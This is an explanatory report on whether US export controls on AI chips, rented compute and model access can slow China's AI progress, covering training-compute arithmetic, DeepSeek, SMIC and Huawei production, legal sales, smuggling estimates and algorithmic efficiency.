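# Chip export controls and controls on AI services: can restricting hardware alone stop China's AI progress?

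## From chips to AI services: what can be controlled

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Training and running a modern AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and American companies design the best chips for the work. The policy assumes that China will not be able to replace these chips for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a briefing by the research arm of Congress, the stated aims are to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including military ones.

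Besides buying chips, a Chinese company can rent time on American chips in a third country, or send requests over the internet to a finished American model and keep the answers. Policies fall into two groups. Chip controls are export rules on AI chips, the machines that make them and large-scale remote use of them. Service controls are the rules and company measures that govern who may use an American model and for what. A government with a hardware-only strategy relies on chip controls and lets AI companies set the terms of access to their models.

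### From the factory to the customer

An AI service takes four steps to reach its customer. First, a factory makes the chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its own chips but has Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) make them in Taiwan. Second, an operator installs the chips in a data centre, often by the thousand, connects them with fast links, and either uses them or rents them out. Third, a developer uses the chips to train a model, which produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Fourth, the developer loads the weights onto chips in a data centre and takes requests from customers through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which a customer's software sends text and gets text back without ever receiving the weights.

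Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without the developer's knowledge or help.

The chips do two jobs, training and inference. In training, the computer has the model predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. In inference, the everyday running of a finished model, the weights stay fixed and the computer only calculates the output.

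A rule of thumb gives the cost of training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D the number of training tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of 6. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working backwards from the error to the correction takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts just the active ones.

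*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) restates a widely used finding from 2022 that a fixed amount of training compute is best used at about 20 tokens per parameter. A small model with 1 billion parameters would therefore train on 20 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second would finish in 400,000 seconds, a little over four and a half days, if it ran at full speed throughout (real chips don't). A model a hundred times larger, trained on a hundred times as many tokens, takes ten thousand times as many operations. The same chip would need about 127 years to train it, and ten thousand such chips would need the original four and a half days. The number of chips a developer can gather in one place therefore matters as much as the quality of each.

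*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) puts inference at about 2 × N operations per token, which is less than training takes, but inference uses compute for as long as the model is in service. Once the small model has processed 60 billion tokens for its customers, three times as many as it was trained on, serving it has used as much compute as training it. A popular model passes that point quickly. Models that write a long reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the final answer, get there sooner because every question uses more tokens. A country therefore needs compute both to train models and to run them, and using someone else's weights removes only the first need.

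### Four points of control

Governments can deny China access at each step in the chain from chips to AI services. How much this achieves depends a good deal on whether the thing denied can be copied once China obtains it.

| Control point | What crosses the border | Who can refuse it | Can the recipient copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware | The US government, by denying a licence; the seller; China's government, which runs its own import approvals | No. Twice the work takes twice the chips |
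| Rented computing power | Data and instructions one way, results the other; the chips stay put | The data-centre operator, at any time; since November 2026 also the US government, for large rentals | No, but the tenant can take home the weights it has trained |
| Weights | A file | The developer, until it publishes the file or a thief takes it | Yes, perfectly and at almost no cost |
| Model access | Requests one way, answers the other | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model; the US government, by order | Not the weights, but the customer can keep the answers |

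Chips are the easiest of these to count but the hardest to take back, because a chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working whatever Washington later decides. Rented access is easier to withdraw. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) point out that operators already meter use for billing and could cut a customer off in real time. But an operator must first know who the customer is, and Tang and Tran add that companies have reached restricted chips through intermediaries that hid the real tenant.

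Once a model's weights are leaked or published, control over them cannot be restored. A single copy can supply a whole country, though every user still needs chips to run it. Model access falls between chips and weights, because the developer can close an account but cannot recall the answers it has already provided. A rival can use those answers for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Chip export rules do not restrict access to those answers.

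Export control law developed around physical goods, and it fits the other rows of the table less well. For nearly twenty years, providing cloud computing power did not count as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. That bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it still needs to pass the Senate.

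### BIS, licences and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the act governs "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control goods that a foreign factory, such as one in Taiwan, makes with American technology or equipment.

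An export licence permits a particular sale. The exporter submits an application describing the goods, the buyer and the use. BIS reviews it with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and chairs the committee that handles disputes among them. Much depends on the standard of review. Officials weigh each application under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial they refuse by default, and few companies apply.

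On 15 January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a strong chip one generation behind its best, to case-by-case review for buyers in China (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each batch. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users based in China or several other countries. BIS may still refuse an application that meets all these conditions.

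The Entity List controls exports by recipient instead of by product. BIS lists foreign organisations that the government judges to be involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been listed since 2019. Because the list works by name, part of a listed company can fall outside it after being sold as a new company. In 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension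 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Violations can be expensive. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay $252 million over 56 unlicensed shipments to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The penalty was the legal maximum, about twice the value of the goods.

Since 2022, American controls have widened in scope but have recently loosened on the chips themselves. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records the history of the October 2022 rule, which covered advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The rule restricted only chips that passed thresholds for both processing and the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling until a revision in October 2023 ended the practice. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth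 memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the framework. It also refused at first to license the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, then allowed sales in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. It allowed sales of the H200 in January 2026 in return for 25 percent. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to block foreign nationals from using its newest models, but lifted the order a few weeks later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*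 (2026) details the November 2026 rule in which BIS formally rescinded the 2025 framework, including the weight control, and introduced licences for chips in data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies.

### What "stopping" China could mean

People who disagree about whether these controls work often have different goals in mind. Tang and Tran find that the policy itself is ambiguous, because the H200 decision leaves unclear whether Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions in which it grows. "Stopping" China's progress can mean at least four different things, and whether hardware controls alone can do it may depend on which one is meant.

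The most ambitious goal is to halt China's AI progress, so that Chinese developers never get past a certain level. Some descriptions of the policy lean this way. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists "choking off" China's access to the future of AI as the first rationale of the 2022 rules. Halting progress is the hardest goal to achieve because the controls must hold indefinitely against every route at once, including Chinese-made chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, recall that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution and wholly failed to keep them from America and continental Europe. They also accept that chip controls make compute harder and more expensive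 for a rival to get in the short term. Their example therefore suggests that a halt is unlikely to work, but it is weak evidence on whether controls can delay progress.

If controls only delay China from reaching the same AI capabilities, their value depends on what happens in the meantime. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes this the crux of the dispute. If AI becomes transformative within two or three years, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expected, even a short delay could cover the period that matters. If it takes ten years or more, sceptics such as the technology analyst Ben Thompson argue, China will have its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have given it a reason to build it faster.

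Another possible aim is to keep a fixed gap, which lets China advance at any speed as long as the United States stays the same distance ahead. The January 2026 rule partly follows this logic. It sets its cap as a ratio to American shipments, and BIS says the conditions ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed American ones. A fixed threshold for chips lets the gap widen as the best chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips, the measure most relevant to AI, has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the ratio between the best chip and a fixed threshold grows about elevenfold in five years, and the gap widens with it unless China makes up the difference itself. To keep the gap steady, officials would have to keep raising the threshold, and they have done so in jumps. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the best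 Nvidia chip in the United States had 23.6 times the processing performance of the best one that China could buy under the 2025 rules. Approval of the H200 cut that to 3.54 times. Both ratios compare single chips and do not account for how many each country has.

The most modest aim is to limit how widely China can run good models, whoever made them, which concerns inference more than training. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by ICLE, thinks a large part of the effect of working controls would be to reduce the amount of AI that China can run. If a Chinese company obtained the exact weights of the best American model tomorrow, any delay and any gap in quality would disappear immediately. But each token would still require 2 × N operations, so with a tenth of an American rival's chips, the company could produce only about a tenth as many tokens, unless it found a way to run the model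 more efficiently.

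## The argument that computing power is a chokepoint

Supporters of chip controls argue that compute is a chokepoint: an input that AI cannot do without, that the United States and its allies can withhold, and that China cannot get elsewhere. The argument has four premises:

1. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need very large amounts of compute.
2. The best chips depend on a few companies within reach of American and allied law.
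3. China cannot make comparable chips in comparable numbers for years.
4. Nothing else, such as better algorithms or more data, can substitute for compute.

All four have to hold for chip controls alone to stop China's AI progress. If one holds only in part, the controls may still raise China's costs and slow its progress.

### How the argument developed

American officials acted on parts of the argument before anyone set it out in full. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that the current phase of controls began in 2018, when the United States pressed the Netherlands not to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to SMIC. At the time, Washington wanted to keep Chinese technology behind in general. By October 2022 it had shifted its focus to AI, because officials had been following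 the "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. The paper covers AI governance in general, with export controls as only one application, and credits a 2018 work by T. Hwang as one of the first to see the importance of compute. It gives four reasons: large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity; sellers can withhold physical chips, whereas data and algorithms spread by copying; officials can count compute; and a handful of companies dominate several steps of its production. The paper also lists ways the approach could fail, including better algorithms, dangerous specialised models that need little compute,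 and the incentive for a target to evade the controls or build its own supply chain.

The supply chain is clearly concentrated. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. American law applies directly to some of these companies, but for others Washington needs allied governments to act, and they have sometimes been slow. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, the Netherlands left gaps in its rules on older machines until September 2024, which gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile. Miller adds that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC before the scheme ended in 2024. Smuggling and rented access further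 weaken the premise that computing power is a chokepoint.

### DeepSeek and the cost of a frontier model

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the hedge fund High-Flyer, seemed to show that a leading model needed far less compute than people had assumed. It released an open-weight model, V3, and reported results comparable to those of leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 with slower chip-to-chip links, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. After DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day.

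The number of chip-hours is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training, this takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. To finish in 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second, which is realistic for an H800. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check with its own formulas, which give about 2.5 million hours, and concludes that DeepSeek did not evade the known scaling laws. Much of the saving in computation came from a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through a small part of the network. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken about 18 times as many operations.

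The dollar figure is much easier to misread. It covers the rent for V3's own training but, as DeepSeek states in its report, excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes the cost of owning a cluster and employing people who knew how to use it. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by mid-2022, before the first chip controls, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, later estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek held 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That spending is almost 300 times the cost in the V3 report, though the servers also did other work. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3, about 4 percent of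 the estimated stock.

DeepSeek's V3 counts against the idea that a competitive model needs tens of thousands of chips for its final training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4 in 2023. But V3 caught up with models that American companies had introduced some months earlier, and catching up may take less compute than being first, since the follower already knows the result is possible. V3 is also a poor test of the controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the first version of the rules allowed.

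DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, thought his company still needed advanced chips. In a 2024 interview that Miller quotes, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." A Chinese executive has some reason to complain about American restrictions whatever their effect, but Liang would have had an equally good reason to say that DeepSeek could do without the best chips if that were true.

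### Why SMIC cannot print the best chips

Whether China can replace American chips depends first on lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, which fit more transistors into the same area. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million. The Dutch government has blocked exports of the machines to China since 2019.

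SMIC therefore works with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To make finer features, it uses multi-patterning, printing a single layer in two, three or four passes. By 2022, SMIC was selling chips of the 7-nanometre class (the name of a manufacturing generation) made without EUV machines. Such a chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need the extra passes. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese factory uses one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra pass also adds a chance of error. They cite estimates that SMIC's next process, of the 5-nanometre class, costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20 percent of the chips it produces are usable.

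Low yields hurt AI chips in particular because these chips are so large. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of chips that escape them drops exponentially with area:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here Y is the yield, D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A the area of the die, the single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of 665 square millimetres has a yield of 26 percent and one of 400 square millimetres a yield of 45 percent. Huawei made almost exactly this change after its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, which had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly from TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives yield as the likely reason in its September 2026 study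 of Huawei's plans.

Fedasiuk and Torres offer supporters of the controls much less reassurance about how many dies China can print. Chinese buyers bought roughly 90 of the relevant DUV machines from ASML in 2024, 70 percent of the company's sales of them. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that China's fleet of several hundred can almost certainly print the 1.6 million dies that Huawei wants for 2026. They call for a ban on further sales and on servicing, since the machines need specialist maintenance about every six months and ASML often provides it on site. Their proposal implies that the premise about Chinese production depends partly on rules that governments have not yet written.

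### Memory and total output

According to Epoch AI, the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A chip has to read the model's active weights from memory to write each token of an answer, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. Huawei's Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second and takes about 9 milliseconds to read 37 gigabytes of weights. Its sister chip, the 950PR, reads 1.6 terabytes a second and takes about 23 milliseconds. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for the first stage of inference, when the model processes the prompt and memory speed matters less.

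Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half of them (750,000) will be 950PRs, which don't use HBM. Another 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 will use HBM made in China. The stockpiles should run out this year.

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing performance. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022.

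| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak 4-bit performance of a leading chip, in operations a second | 2 × 10¹⁵ (Ascend 950) | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ (B300) |
| Memory speed of a leading chip | 4 terabytes a second (Ascend 950DT) | 8 terabytes a second (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC, for the new Rubin chip) |
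| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. This gap between the companies is very large, but it is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia also sells to the rest of the world and both countries have other chip designers. Estimates of Chinese production have also been wrong before. Miller reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while Epoch AI puts the figure at 800,000. The stockpile of TSMC dies may explain much of the difference.

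*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images as a separate check on the scale. It estimates from rooftop cooling equipment how much power a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia can supply to chips, and from that how many chips the campus holds. The result is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is among the largest AI sites in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's 910C chip at 0.76 of an H100 and estimate that 907,000 had been sold by the end of March 2026. Together, those chips would equal about 690,000 H100s, well short of Colossus 2 alone. They rate the newer Ascend 950 at only about half an H100, so Huawei lost performance per chip when it switched to Chinese factories.

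The Chinese market shows signs of the same shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in its own data centre, which would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Huawei has put off its sales abroad, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

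Huawei compares better with Nvidia on some measures other than peak performance. If a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chip may be good value for inference that depends on memory speed. Huawei also links more chips into one fast system, with 384 in a product it introduced last year against 72 in Nvidia's equivalent, and Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley thinks that such engineering is narrowing the effective gap. But Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training wherever they can get them.

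For now, The Straits Times reports, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers train largely on Nvidia chips and run more of their finished models on domestic ones. Li (2026) describes a similar split in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, may be an exception. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the company's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, Chinese hardware can already support a large training run, and the main problems are quantity and cost.

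Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each generation, in 2027 and 2028. But Nvidia is improving faster, so Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's best chip and Huawei's to reach about 17.5 times next year, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Memory should become less of a problem as Chinese factories expand. Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) over Chinese-made supply falls from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, its lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia a lead of about 100 times, so Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia if it used Chinese memory alone. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would produce about 11 percent as much.

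After that the forecasts become much less certain. Huawei's main hope is LogicFolding, a technique that stacks layers of circuits to make up for coarser printing. The first Ascend chip to use it should arrive in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip. Epoch AI also doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then. These estimates support the claim that China cannot catch up in chips this decade, provided that the controls on chipmaking machines stay in place. They do not support stronger claims, such as the one in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia makes in 2026.

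### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to hold back. Daniel Castro makes this case in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. Five years ago, Chinese AI companies bought Nvidia chips and wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Once they could no longer count on American supplies, they had to invest in alternatives, and Huawei gained a large home market without its strongest rival. Castro accepts that the controls have delayed projects and forced companies to use weaker chips. But he thinks the long-term result will be a stronger China with its own chips, software and customers, while American companies lose the revenue that pays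 for their research.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a commercial interest in the same conclusion. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia held about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Domestic chips now have more than half. This doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese factories make enough chips, because Huawei's share also rises when Nvidia cannot sell. Still, the extra customers bring Huawei money and experience, and every program written for its chips makes the next one easier to write.

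Supporters reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before October 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* says that Chinese state funds have put more than $40 billion into older types of chip since 2014, aiming to meet 70 percent of the country's needs by 2030. The controls may have brought such goals forward. CSIS reports that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards more than 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says the controls "supercharged" an effort that was already decades old.

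A ban on Nvidia chips gives Chinese buyers a reason to choose Huawei, while a ban on EUV machines takes away the means of making Huawei's chips well. Miller argues that without the ban on machines, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more since, and that with state money it would likely have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. If Miller is right, free trade in machines would have brought self-sufficiency much sooner than the controls have. Castro's objection is therefore strong against the ban on chips but weak against the ban on machines.

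Selling chips again would also have an immediate drawback. CFR calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The hoped-for benefit is that Chinese developers would stay dependent on Nvidia, but that has looked less likely since January, when BIS opened the way for H200 sales. By then Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips, and Castro himself notes that Chinese agencies and industry groups have resisted a return to American suppliers. Perhaps Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, or perhaps the controls persuaded it never to rely on American chips again. Either way, loosening the controls now is unlikely to restore the old dependence.

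### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Even if China stays short of chips, it might need fewer of them, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, collects estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took on H800s, which have slower links between chips, and its results were no better. The paper concludes that even the most effective hardware controls could not completely halt progress in the countries they target. Training on a stronger model's answers might also reduce the compute needed.

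Suppose a Chinese developer has one twenty-sixth of an American rival's compute, the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, and its supply never grows. By a rough calculation, if efficiency triples every year, the developer can train the equivalent of today's best American model in about three years, because 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. If efficiency improves 60-fold every year, it needs less than ten months.

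The usual reply is that the American developer can use the same methods. If both sides become three times as efficient, the one with 26 times the chips can still train with 26 times the effective compute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom CSIS quotes, argues that companies respond to such savings by spending more on training, because a more intelligent system is worth so much to them. CSIS adds that American companies were adapting DeepSeek's techniques within weeks of their publication. They had already found some of those techniques themselves and kept them secret. This secrecy favours the American side, which can learn from DeepSeek's papers without publishing as much in return.

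Scarcity may still give Chinese developers a stronger reason to economise on computing power. Ben Thompson has pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements are well suited to chips with slow links between them, such as the H800. Any resulting lead in efficiency would shrink as American companies copied the methods. The lead would last longer if those companies had so many chips that they didn't bother to copy, but the cost of training gives them good reason to do so.

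The reply works if the aim is to keep a gap, but much less well if the aim is to stop China from reaching a particular capability, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack. Efficiency gains bring that capability closer every year, whatever the other side does with its own chips. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, a training run that takes 27,000 chips today would take 1,000 of the same chips in three years, half as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

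## How Chinese companies obtain American computing power

Chinese developers use American chips in addition to those that Huawei can make. They buy the American chips under licence, smuggle them into the country or rent them in foreign data centres. The chokepoint argument depends on how much computing power they get in these ways and how much of it the United States can cut off.

### Legal purchases

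BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits used to store each number (the bit length). An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it runs half as fast, but its TPP is almost the same, so a manufacturer cannot make a chip look weaker by quoting its speed in a different format.

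The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the October 2023 limits, has a TPP of only about 2,400 but fast memory, so it suits inference better than training. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, puts Nvidia's 2024 income from the H20 at $12 billion to $15 billion, on sales of hundreds of thousands of chips. When the US government blocked the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The government reversed its decision that summer, but by then Chinese authorities were telling companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. According to Brookings, Nvidia sold none after the reversal.

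The H200 is a much bigger concession. It has the processing power of an H100, more than six times that of an H20, and faster memory than either. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newest chips do not. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

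Beijing was less eager. Brookings says that by mid-May Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but none had bought any. Brookings compares this to China's handling of payment cards. Chinese regulators kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market for years, accepting worse service while the local network, UnionPay, caught up. The H20 episode gave Beijing another reason to hold back, since Washington had shown that it might withdraw a chip after Chinese companies had come to rely on it.

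In July, Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought it wanted to ease a shortage of training chips temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A month later, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Tencent, which runs WeChat, had each received about 10,000 H200 chips and had American permission to buy up to 100,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland, and regulators suggested Hong Kong. But Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia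 H200 shipments reach China*.

These 20,000 chips equal a little over 2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. They matter more to the companies that received them, since 10,000 H200s are enough to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in less than 12 days. Legal sales have so far done little to relieve China's overall shortage, mostly because of Beijing's own policy. If Beijing changed that policy, ByteDance and Tencent alone could import another 180,000 chips under existing American approvals.

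### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide because researchers can observe the trade only indirectly. At the median estimate, smuggled chips provided almost as much computing power as all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, assuming each chip and its share of the servers and cooling needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts. The figure covers a later period than Epoch AI's and would represent more computing power if many of the chips were newer than the H100. The two estimates are therefore only roughly comparable, though they agree on the order of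 magnitude.

SemiAnalysis derived its figure by comparing the chips that factories ship with the data centres that operators report outside China. Only paying subscribers can see the full data, but part of the argument rests on public trade statistics. The value of server imports from Taiwan that China records is 75 times the value of server exports to China that Taiwan records. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation. China's customs service records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan's records where they go next, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for this trade. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

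Nanos and colleagues look at the prices of servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia. These servers averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips. Average prices don't show which chips are in a particular server, and some shipments may have had licences. But the prices are hard to explain without a large trade in restricted hardware, and the statistics omit anything that importers mislabel.

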